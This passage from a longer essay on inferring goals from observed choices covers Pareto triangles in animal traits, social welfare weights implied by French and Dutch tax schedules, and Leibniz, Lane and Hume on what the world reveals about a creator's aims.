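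For example, suppose the archetypes for three tasks are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). If the θs are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the best body is at (2, 1). An observer who knows the archetypes and sees a species at (2, 1) can recover the θs exactly. But the θs don't show how important each task is, because a task can also have a high θ if performance at it drops quickly away from its archetype.

The edges are straight only if distance is measured the same way for every task. A small change in beak length may greatly affect how well a bird reaches nectar but barely affect how well it crushes seeds. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013) found in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* that under more general assumptions, the shapes usually keep their corners but their edges curve mildly. Biologists may also count too few corners if they measure only some of the traits, because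 they then see a flattened view of the full shape. A tetrahedron, for example, can look like a triangle.

### Measuring a triangle

Shoval and colleagues looked for triangles in data that other biologists had published. Their test works as follows.

1. Plot the animals on two axes and find the convex hull of the points.
2. Find the smallest triangle that encloses the hull.
3. Divide the triangle's area by the hull's. A ratio of 1 means that the hull is a perfect triangle.
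4. Generate 10,000 artificial data sets by drawing each of the two traits independently from its observed distribution.
5. Count how many of these have a lower ratio than the real data. Their share is the p-value.

| Animals | Traits on the two axes | Tasks at the three corners | Ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin's ground finches (six species) | Body size and beak shape | Probing for nectar and insects; crushing large, hard seeds; crushing small, soft seeds | 1.07 | Below 0.0001 |
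| Leaf-cutter ants (one species) | Head width and relative length of the poison sac | Nursing and gardening; foraging; soldiering | 1.09 | Below 0.0001 |
| Microbats (108 species) | Body mass and wing shape | Catching insects among plants; catching insects high in the air; catching large prey among plants | 1.13 | Below 0.03 |

The finch data had five measurements per bird. Two combinations of these, which mostly reflect body size and beak shape, accounted for 99% of the variation. The data points therefore lay close to a plane, as the theory predicts for three tasks.

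The animals' behaviour gives some independent support. The medium ground finch, inside the triangle, eats a broad range of seeds. The large cactus finch eats nectar and large seeds, a diet between those of the two specialists it resembles. The bats' triangle depends partly on one extreme species, and Shoval and colleagues acknowledge that removing it can raise the p-value, but they add that all four species nearest that corner hunt insects high in the air, which is very rare among the other bats in the data. The formal test doesn't use this kind of evidence, and a biologist who already knows where the corners are may too easily find a task to suit each one.

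Other data sets formed lines instead of triangles. In 29 species of rodents, the relative areas of the three molars ran from about 1:1:1 in plant-eaters to 2:1:0 in meat-eaters, with omnivores in between. Shoval and colleagues explain the line as a trade-off between two diets. But the second molar has a third of the total area at both ends of the line, and so everywhere between them. A rule of tooth growth that always gave the second molar a third of the total would keep rodents on the same line whatever they ate. The researchers accept that physical and developmental constraints can produce such lines. Diet still matters, since a growth rule alone wouldn't explain why plant-eaters are at one end and meat-eaters at the other.

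They found another line in the bacterium *E. coli*, using the activity of the 200 gene switches that varied most over time. As the bacteria ran out of room to grow, activity moved steadily from genes for growth to genes for surviving stress. Here the data processing may have contributed to the line. The researchers measured each group of genes by its share of total activity, so one share could rise only if others fell. If the two groups had made up all the activity, every point would have been on a straight line regardless of the bacteria's tasks.

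### Three families also make a triangle

The test builds its artificial data sets as if every point were an independent observation. Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that the points often aren't independent, which makes the p-values too low. Related species resemble each other because they inherited traits from a common ancestor. In the finch data, each point is the average for one species on one island, so the same species can appear several times.

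Suppose, for example, that three ancestral species differed by chance, and each has a hundred descendants that still look almost like it. The 300 points form three tight clumps, and unless the clumps lie on a line, their hull is almost a perfect triangle. Drawing the two traits independently combines every horizontal position with every vertical one, which gives up to nine clumps whose hull is roughly a rectangle. The smallest triangle around a rectangle has twice its area, so the ratio of triangle area to hull area is about 2 for the artificial data and about 1 for the real data. The result would look like overwhelming evidence for a triangle, although the data contain only three independent observations, and any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle.

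Two papers renewed the criticism in 2021. Mikami and Iwasaki proposed a version of the test that takes the family tree into account. Sun and Zhang tested ParTI, the software that grew out of Shoval and colleagues' work, on real and simulated data that optimisation had not shaped. They reported very high rates of false positives, which they blamed on shared ancestry and on researchers' freedom in processing their data.

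That freedom could produce a false triangle in the bat data, for example. The data include seven wing measurements, and the published triangle plots only one of them against body mass. If none of the seven formed a real triangle with mass and the tests were independent, a researcher who tried all seven would have a 19% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.03.

Adler and colleagues, from the same group as Shoval, rejected the conclusions of both papers in 2022. They introduced their own control for shared ancestry, SibSwap, and reported that the published results still held when they applied it. They also argued that researchers had checked whether different ways of processing the data gave the same shapes.

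A better control can show that a triangle is unlikely to result from ancestry alone, but it can't show that the corners are the best bodies for particular tasks. Shoval and colleagues had already suggested more direct tests. Biologists could measure how well different animals perform a task. The theory fails if an animal from the middle of the triangle outperforms one close to the corner for that task. It also fails if a mutant does better at every task than the existing animals. And if biologists let a mutant that does worse at every task evolve where all the tasks matter, its descendants should move back towards the frontier. Measuring performance is harder than plotting published measurements but easier than measuring fitness.

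Researchers have applied the idea much more widely. Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015), in *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, plotted the body mass and lifespan of 2,105 warm-blooded species and found that the points roughly formed a triangle, with bats, shrews and whales near its corners. All bats share a common ancestor, as do all whales, so either group could be near a corner because of its ancestry or because of a specialised way of life. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype* (2025) uses the same theory to interpret differences between people's brains.

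### Reading weights off a tax schedule

Unlike a finch's beak, a tax schedule is something people choose. Governments rarely say how much they value a euro for a poor person compared with a euro for a rich one, but their tax schedules may imply an answer. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005) assume that the existing schedule is the best one by the government's own standards and work out which weights on people's incomes would make it so.

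Suppose the government takes one more euro from everyone who earns more than a certain amount and leaves the rest of the schedule alone. Those people lose a euro each. Around the threshold, the tax on additional earnings is now higher, so people there work a little less and pay less tax. The government shares out what it gains on balance equally among the whole population. If the schedule was already the best one, the benefit to everybody must exactly equal the loss to those above the threshold, in the government's own valuation. Solving for the weight on those people gives

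S(w) = 1 − [t(w) / (1 − t(w))] × [1 / (1 + 1/ε)] × [w f(w) / (1 − F(w))]

S(w) is the average weight of everyone who can earn at least w per hour, on a scale where the average for the whole population is 1. The marginal tax rate t(w) is the share of an additional euro that a person at w pays in tax. The *elasticity* ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per hour rises by 1%. F(w) is the share of the population below w, and f(w) measures how many people are close to w, so the last bracket compares the number of people at the threshold with the number above it. (This version assumes that a change in income alone doesn't affect how much people work.)

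For example, suppose the marginal rate is 50% and the last bracketed term equals 2. If the elasticity is 0.25, the weight is 1 − 1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so a euro for the people above w is worth 60% as much to the government as a euro for an average person. If the elasticity is 2, the same schedule implies a weight of −0.33. When people respond strongly to taxes, a high rate raises little revenue, so a government that sets one anyway must care little about the people who pay it.

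A negative weight means that the government would gain, by its own standards, from making those people poorer. It also means that a tax cut for them would raise revenue, because they would work more. Everyone could then be better off, so the schedule is dominated, as T is in the five-world example.

This may have happened in France. Bourguignon and Spadaro concluded that the French authorities either believed that people respond little to taxes or gave the richest taxpayers zero or negative weight. In 2005 they thought the weights would be negative only if the elasticities were unreasonably high. The published version, *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012), describes negative weights as possible under "some plausible scenario" for how people respond. The method can't show which explanation is right, because the tax schedule depends on both the government's priorities and its beliefs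 about taxpayers.

The weights also apply to euros, not to people's well-being. A government that cared equally about everyone's well-being would still give a rich person a lower weight, because an extra euro does less for someone who already has a lot. We should therefore expect weights to fall steadily as income rises.

### What Dutch parties proposed

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, found that they don't. Before each Dutch election, the main parties voluntarily submit detailed plans to CPB, the official bureau for economic policy analysis, which calculates their effects. Jacobs and colleagues used four parties' tax and benefit plans for the 2002 election, data on 29,229 employees, and CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes. The parties had the same estimates when they made their plans, which largely solves the problem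 of unknown beliefs.

The researchers first calculated the weights implied by the existing system. If we leave out some small effects, the weight on people with income z is

g(z) = 1 + ε h(z) × T′ / (1 − T′) + ε z × T″ / (1 − T′)²

T′ is the marginal tax rate at income z and T″ is how fast that rate rises with income. The term h(z) describes how the total income people earn at each income level changes as that level rises. It is positive where the total grows and negative where it shrinks, as it does among high earners.

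The weights rose from the working poor to the 25th percentile of earnings, stayed high until about the middle and then fell, ending slightly below zero for top earners. People without jobs had only a slightly higher weight than the working poor. The rise towards the middle came mainly from the distribution of earnings and partly from marginal tax rates, which increased up to the middle. A government that put the poor first would have taken more from middle earners.

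All four parties kept this pattern:

| Party | Some of its proposals | Effect on the weights | Change from the existing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist Party (SP) | Higher tax rates at all incomes, higher benefits for people without jobs | Higher for people without jobs and near the middle, lower at the top | 14% |
| Labour Party (PvdA) | A tax credit for workers that shrinks at higher incomes | Lower at the top | 2–3% |
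| Christian Democrats (CDA) | More support aimed at families with low incomes | Lower in the middle | 5% |
| Conservative liberals (VVD) | A top tax rate three percentage points lower | Higher at the top | 2–3% |

The last column gives the change in the variance of the weights relative to the existing system. The parties differ in the expected direction, but the differences are small compared with what the parties have in common. Even the Socialist Party gave people with middle incomes a higher weight than the poor.

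Studies of several other countries have also found weights that don't fall steadily with income. Jacobs and colleagues report negative weights for top earners in Denmark and France, but not in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) applied the method to 17 EU countries and the United States, and estimated people's responses from the same data that recorded their incomes.

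### Preferences, errors or politics

The negative weights at the top could easily come from a wrong assumption about how strongly people respond to taxes. With Jacobs and colleagues' figures, the weight on top earners reaches zero at a marginal rate of about 57%, including indirect taxes such as VAT. If people respond half as strongly, that rate rises to about 73%, and the negative weights disappear. A left-wing party that expected a weak response could therefore propose high top rates without wanting to harm the rich.

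Such an error can't explain the low weights on the poor. The weights still rose from the poor to the middle when Jacobs and colleagues raised or lowered all the responses by half, and when they separately analysed single people, single parents, and couples with and without children.

The parties may have wanted something that the model leaves out. If they thought that work was good for people in itself, they would have kept marginal tax rates low for the lowest earners, even if that meant giving them less support. The method would then underestimate how much the parties cared about the poor, just as leaving a goal off the list distorted the weights in the five-world example.

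Some of the weights look like side effects of the rules. The Socialist Party planned to withdraw a child benefit completely at an income of €90,000, which produced a sharp rise and fall in the weights near that income. The party probably wanted a simple cut-off and didn't consider that it implied valuing a euro much more for families just below €90,000 than for families just above it. The formula is very sensitive to such details because it depends on how fast the tax rate changes, so Bourguignon and Spadaro rely mostly on the average weight above each income level, which can be calculated without that rate of change.

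Jacobs and colleagues favour a political explanation. Many Dutch voters have middle incomes, so a party that wants to win has a reason to favour them whatever it thinks of the poor. Parties also have to form coalitions after an election, so they may avoid proposals that partners would reject. The researchers therefore use the term "political weights", which combine what a party wants for each group with what it hopes to gain from that group's votes. Their evidence fits this account but doesn't separate the two motives, because a party that sincerely put the middle class first could have written the same programme.

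The parties' proposals are close to the existing system, which also casts doubt on the inferred weights. The method assumes that each party could have proposed any tax schedule. If a party believes it can change only a little in one term, its best available programme will be close to the existing system whatever its priorities are. The inferred weights will then mostly be those of earlier governments, because the method treats a limit on change as a priority. Dutch marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, although the country had six governments in that time.

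In that case, the direction of a proposed change is better evidence of a party's priorities than the weights of the whole schedule. The Socialist Party proposed to raise benefits for people without jobs by about 8%, while the conservative liberals left those benefits almost unchanged and proposed to cut the top tax rate. These proposals distinguish the two parties much more clearly than their weights do.

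## Inferring a creator's aims from the world: Leibniz and Hume

In the oldest version of the inverse problem, the observed outcome is the whole world, and the task is to infer what its creator wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) consistently held that someone who studies God's works can recognise their excellence and so discover their maker. He therefore rejected the view that whatever God decrees is good by definition. If it were, any world would count as good, and people could learn nothing about its creator from the actual one.

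But the world contains much misery and sin. An observer who considers only happiness, or only virtue, will conclude that God didn't aim at it. Leibniz answered in the *Theodicy* (1710) that God has many goals and chose the world that is best for all of them together.

### Antecedent and consequent will

In §22 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz distinguishes two kinds of will. God's *antecedent will* is his inclination towards each good, taken separately, in proportion to how good it is. God has an antecedent will to save everybody and to prevent all sin, and would do so if no stronger reason stood in the way. His *consequent will* is his final decision, which results from all the antecedent wills together, as a body's motion results from all the forces acting on it.

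The forces correspond to weights. If one force pulls four units in the direction of A and another pulls three in the direction of B, the feasible world furthest in the direction of their combined pull is the one with the highest 4A + 3B. Among the five worlds, this is R. A creator with only the antecedent will for A would have chosen P, and one with only the antecedent will for B would have chosen Q.

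Leibniz believed that the goods God aims at conflict, so no world is best for every goal and God has to compromise. He accepted that God could have made a world without sin or suffering, but thought it would have been worse as a whole. In §119 he writes that the happiness of rational creatures is one of God's aims, but "not his whole aim, nor even his final aim". In §118 he says that God certainly values a human being more than a lion, but that we can't be sure God prefers one human being to the whole species of lions. This rules out strict priority for humans, but Leibniz doesn't say how many lions would outweigh one person.

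In §325, Leibniz makes a second comparison, between the human soul and air under pressure in a glass vessel. The air pushes against every part of the glass but breaks out only where the glass is weakest, so the forces don't lead to a compromise. Both comparisons can be right, because the same weights can lead to a compromise on a curved frontier and to an extreme on a straight one.

In a letter of 1697, Leibniz says that we sometimes have to add reasons together and sometimes multiply them (quoted in Roinila, 2023, *Leibniz's Vectorial Model of Rational Decision-Making and Bounded Rationality*).

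### Simple laws and rich phenomena

Leibniz also described the best world more abstractly in the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), where God chooses the world that is "simplest in hypotheses" and "richest in phenomena". The hypotheses are the laws or decrees by which God runs the world, and the phenomena are everything that happens in it.

Every possible world follows some rule, so order alone wouldn't distinguish one world from another. Leibniz compares this to a line drawn freely by hand. Some equation always fits the line, but if the equation is very complicated, the line looks irregular. Leibniz therefore needed the rule to be simple as well. Some goals and weights always fit a single choice, just as some equation always fits the line.

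His readers disagree about whether God had to give up some simplicity to get more richness. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thinks so. He argues that a world whose only metal was copper, or whose only animal was the amoeba, would have simpler laws because it contained so little. Laws that are too simple lead to monotony, and phenomena that are too varied lead to chaos. Rescher draws the possible worlds along a curve, with very orderly worlds at one end and very varied ones at the other, and puts the best world in between. George Gale proposed a different rule, which divides richness by simplicity. (This makes sense only if a lower number means simpler laws.)

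Roinila supports Rescher by comparing God's choice to finding the curve along which a ball rolls fastest from one point to a lower point off to the side, a problem Leibniz helped solve in the 1690s. The straight line is shortest, but a path that starts more steeply lets the ball gain speed sooner, so the fastest path is a curve that balances length against speed.

David Blumenfeld, Donald Rutherford and Lloyd Strickland deny that God had to balance anything, because they think the best world is both the richest and the one with the simplest laws or means. Strickland's *Leibniz Reinterpreted* (2006) argues that "hypotheses" are God's decrees, because the *Discourse* treats them as expenses that a wise being keeps to a minimum. God can therefore keep his decrees to a minimum and still create as much as possible.

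Strickland relies on a 1679 letter to the philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, in which Leibniz says that God has to seek simple laws to find room for as many things as possible. Using other laws, he says, would be like building with round stones, which waste more space than they fill. In a 1697 essay, Leibniz compares creation to a game in which a player has to cover a board with tiles. Strickland illustrates this with pentominoes, a puzzle in which twelve pieces of five squares each have to fill a 60-square board. A 3-by-20 board has only two solutions. A player who puts a piece in the wrong place will have to leave another one out, while the right arrangement uses all twelve.

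Rutherford gives a different reason why order and richness go together. On his reading of Leibniz, God arranged creatures in a continuous series of degrees of perfection, which leaves no gaps and so has room for the most beings. Strickland replies that Leibniz discovered the principle of continuity in the mid-1680s, several years after the letter to Malebranche.

Some passages are hard to assign to either side. One translation of a heading in the *Discourse* has simplicity "balanced against" richness, which suggests a trade-off, but Strickland translates it as "in balance with". In §208 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz says that simplicity and productivity reduce to a single advantage, producing as much perfection as possible, which suggests that they don't compete. But he then imagines a greater effect that God could achieve only by less simple means, and says that it would be worth less overall,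 because a wise being's means are also ends of a sort. This is reasoning about a trade-off, although Leibniz may have granted the case only for the sake of argument.

Strickland seems right about the letter and the *Discourse*, where Leibniz repeatedly describes the means as the simplest and the results as the greatest. Rescher's reading fits §208 better. In terms of the five worlds, they disagree about which worlds are feasible. On Rescher's reading, God chooses from a frontier, while on Strickland's, God can choose a world that scores (10, 10) on simplicity and richness. Even on Strickland's reading, God sacrifices some happiness and goodness, because Leibniz says that creatures have only as much of them as the universe "could allow". Strickland takes this to mean as much as is compatible with the greatest richness, which would give richness strict priority over happiness.

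### Is there a best world at all?

A common objection to Leibniz is that no world can be the best, because God could always have added something good. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines a world full of dancing girls and happy creatures, to which God could add more of both.

Lane (2010), in *Leibniz's Best World Claim Restructured*, replies that this works only if a single good determines how good a world is. If there are several goods, and more of one means less of another, some combination may be the best. Strickland, in *Determining the Best of All Possible Worlds*, develops the same reply with five goods: happiness, virtue, the number of free creatures, simple laws and variety. He argues that happiness conflicts with three of the others, because laws without exceptions sometimes hurt people, a varied world includes parasites, and courage requires hardship. He doesn't say which of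 the five goods count or how much weight each has.

A conflict between goals makes a best world possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose worlds contain 1, 2, 3 or more happy creatures, and each extra creature complicates the laws, so that a world with n creatures scores n on happiness and 1/n on simplicity. More happiness always means less simplicity, but the sum of the two scores keeps rising (2, 2.5, 3.33 and so on), so there is no best world.

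The world's size raises another problem. Strickland accepts that space has no limits, so God could keep the same laws and kinds of creatures but make twice as many of each. If the world already had more happiness than suffering, this would double the surplus without any loss of simplicity or variety.

In §124 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz says that repeating the same thing adds nothing of value. A library of a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil is poor, he says, and Midas was less rich when he had only gold. If copies add nothing, doubling the population doesn't improve the world, but someone who thinks each happy life has its own value will disagree.

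### Lane's "value problem"

Even if there is a best world, Leibniz's two criteria don't determine which one it is. Lane borrows a curve from the physicist Max Tegmark that shows how the richness of a world might depend on the number of its basic rules. Up to a point, more rules make the world richer, but after that they get in each other's way. The following numbers are invented, but have the same pattern:

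| Number of rules | Richness | Richness minus 1.5 per rule | Richness divided by number of rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | −0.5 | 1.4 |

The world with five rules is dominated, since the world with four is both simpler and richer. Here simplicity and richness go together, as in Leibniz's example of the round stones. The other four worlds are on the frontier. If simplicity is only a means to richness, four rules are best. If we subtract 1.5 from richness for each rule, three are best, and if we divide richness by the number of rules, two are best.

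Lane calls the missing piece the *value problem*. An aircraft designer can't decide how much speed to give up for payload without knowing whether the plane is for spraying crops or carrying passengers. Similarly, we can't say how God would combine simplicity and richness without knowing what the world is for.

Lane considers two purposes that Leibniz suggested. The first is to give pleasure to minds, which enjoy variety when they can find order in it. Lane objects that this is little comfort to someone with a chronic illness. The second is to bring things into existence, because existence is good in itself. But simple laws would then matter only as a means, and God would have reason to create every possible world instead of choosing one. Lane also considers balancing the amount of reality against the amount of suffering, but says that humans have no way to compare the two.

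He himself proposes that God acted out of love and became the world to share its experiences. From this he derives three requirements. The world must have a single, extremely simple origin. Its laws must be reversible, meaning that each state of the world determines the state before it, so that no information is lost. Among reversible laws, God chooses those that produce the greatest richness.

Lane proposes assuming a purpose and then checking whether the world fits it, as an engineer might compare an existing aeroplane with the requirements of a mission. But an aeroplane can suit several missions, just as R is the best world under several rules. A good fit therefore supports a purpose only to the extent that other plausible purposes would have led to a different world.

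### Testing the claim against the universe

In an earlier paper, *The Best of Possible Worlds*, Lane (2006) makes Leibniz's claim more precise by dividing richness by the complexity of the laws and initial conditions. He measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies them. For richness, he adapts a measure by the physicists Julian Barbour and Lee Smolin, which depends on how easily we can identify each part of a system from its surroundings.

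Lane explains this measure of richness with a city of identical houses. For each house, we count how many steps outwards we have to go before its surroundings are unique. The city's richness is the sum of 1 divided by that number for every house. A city of 100 houses on winding streets, where each house takes two steps, has a richness of 50, while a city of 100 houses on a regular grid, where each takes ten, has a richness of 10. To give credit for change, Lane applies the measure to a series of snapshots over time, which gives a forest a higher score than a junkyard.

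Nobody can calculate these numbers for the universe, so Lane proposes an indirect test. Intelligent life probably doesn't require the best possible universe. If God chose the best one, the laws should be simpler and the universe richer than our existence requires. Lane compares this with the theory that every mathematically possible universe exists and that we live in a random one that can support us. He concedes that simple laws fit both theories, because Tegmark argued that random observers would find themselves under the simplest laws that allow observers. But Lane thinks such observers should expect a universe only just rich enough to contain them.

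He finds much more richness than that. There are billions of galaxies, although one might have been enough for us, and the universe extends beyond what we can see. He also predicts that it will keep producing new structure forever, since a longer history is a richer one, and points out that its expansion is speeding up.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Astronomers already knew about the accelerating expansion when Lane wrote, so predicting it wasn't risky. The rival theory may also predict a large universe. The simplest laws that produce one galaxy may well produce billions, and a universe with more galaxies probably has more observers, so a random observer should expect to live in a large one.

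The test also compares the universe with the minimum that observers need, so it can't establish Leibniz's claim that the universe is the best God could have made. A universe could be richer than that minimum and still be less rich than another possible one, just as T is well above the lowest scores on the list even though R dominates it.

Lane's measure brings back the objection that God could always have added more. A city with 200 houses on winding streets has a richness of 100 instead of 50. If the same laws can govern a larger universe with equally irregular structure, the ratio of richness to complexity rises with size and may have no maximum.

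In the later paper, Lane lists three discoveries that would refute his revised claim: a real loss of information anywhere in the universe, strong evidence that life exists only on Earth, or an alternative set of reversible laws with an equally simple origin that would produce more richness. Only the third is about what else God could have made. Lane admits that finding such laws would take simulations far beyond anything published. Finding poorer alternatives, however many, would not prove the claim.

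The two papers also combine simplicity and richness differently. The first divides richness by complexity, while the second sets fixed requirements and then maximises richness. Lane thinks the same universe fits both.

### Hume's four hypotheses

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), three characters debate what we can learn about God from nature. In Part XI, Cleanthes, who believes that nature is the work of a designer, suggests that God is good but has limited power. Such a God may have to accept a smaller evil to avoid a greater one. Cleanthes thinks "benevolence, regulated by wisdom, and limited by necessity" could have produced a world like ours.

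Philo, the sceptic, agrees that the world may be consistent with such a God, but denies that we could infer this God from the world. He lists four features of nature that cause most suffering, and none of them seems necessary to him:

- Pain, as well as pleasure, drives animals to act. A mere reduction in pleasure might have been enough.
- The world runs on general laws, with no exceptions to prevent disasters.
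- Nature gives each species barely enough ability to survive. Philo would ask only for people to be more industrious.
- The parts of nature often do too much or too little. Rain is useful, for example, but there are droughts and floods.

Philo then considers four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, they are perfectly malicious, they include both goodness and malice, or they have neither. He rejects the first two because the world contains both good and evil, and the third because nature's laws are uniform and show no sign of a struggle between goodness and malice. He considers the fourth by far the most probable. In his view, the source of all things cares no more about good and evil than about heat and cold.

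His rejection of the first hypothesis assumes that a perfectly good creator wants only to make creatures happy and can do so. Leibniz's God has other goals, so an imperfectly happy world could come either from a creator that is indifferent to happiness or from one that weighs it against richness or simple laws.

The third hypothesis is less distinct from the others than it looks. Let h be the total happiness in a world minus the total suffering. A good creator wants h to be high and a malicious one wants it to be low. If a single creator gives goodness a weight of w and malice a weight of 1 − w, the value of a world is

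wh − (1 − w)h = (2w − 1)h

This creator makes the same choices as a perfectly good one if w is above ½, and the same choices as a perfectly malicious one if w is below ½. If w is exactly ½, every world is worth zero, and the creator is indifferent among them.

Two separate creators could still produce a mixed world by bargaining. Suppose h can be anything from 0 to 10, the good creator's score is h, the malicious one's is 10 − h, and both score 0 if they don't agree. By Nash's rule, they choose the world that maximizes the product of their scores, h(10 − h), so h is 5. They could agree on this before creating anything and then set up uniform laws. Uniform laws are therefore evidence against creators who are still fighting, but not against creators who have made a deal.

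### What else could the creator have made?

In §10 of the *Theodicy*, Leibniz says that he can't show in detail why worlds without sin or unhappiness would be worse, because nobody can lay out infinitely many worlds and compare them. Instead, he asks readers to conclude that this world is the best from the fact that God chose it. His argument therefore starts from God's wisdom, goodness and power, which he thought he could prove independently, and ends with a claim about the world, so he isn't using the world as evidence of what God wanted.

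Leibniz also needed God to have alternatives. In the *Confessio philosophi*, a dialogue he wrote around 1672, he held that good and evil both follow inevitably from God's nature, as mathematical truths do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he later gave up this view because it left no room for freedom. The view would also have made the world useless as evidence of God's aims. If only one world is possible, it is the best available world for every goal and every set of weights, including those of a malicious creator.

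Philo assumes that better alternatives existed. He compares the world to a noisy, dark, uncomfortable house. The architect might prove that changing any one door or window would make the house worse, but Philo replies that a good architect would have designed the whole house differently. This is a sound objection to anyone who defends the world by justifying each evil separately, since a world that no small change would improve may still be much worse than a very different one. But Philo has never seen another universe, so he can't know whether a better design was possible.

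Philo admits that it would be presumptuous for creatures as ignorant as we are to claim that God could easily have removed the four causes of suffering. He and Leibniz agree that if we had independent proof of God's goodness, the evils we see wouldn't be enough to overturn it. But Philo thinks that we have no such proof and must infer God's goodness from the world, and that the world doesn't support the inference.

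How strongly a mixed world counts against a good creator depends on how likely such a creator was to have nothing better to choose. Suppose an observer starts with equal odds on a good creator and an indifferent one, and thinks an indifferent creator would produce a mixed world 90% of the time. If the observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the best available world was mixed, seeing a mixed world lowers the probability of a good creator from 50% to 10%. If the observer puts that chance at 90%, the probability stays at 50%. The observer cannot learn which figure to use by examining the world.

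By the same reasoning, the happiness in the world does not rule out a malicious creator. Such a creator may also have had limited options, and the worst world it could make may have contained some happiness.
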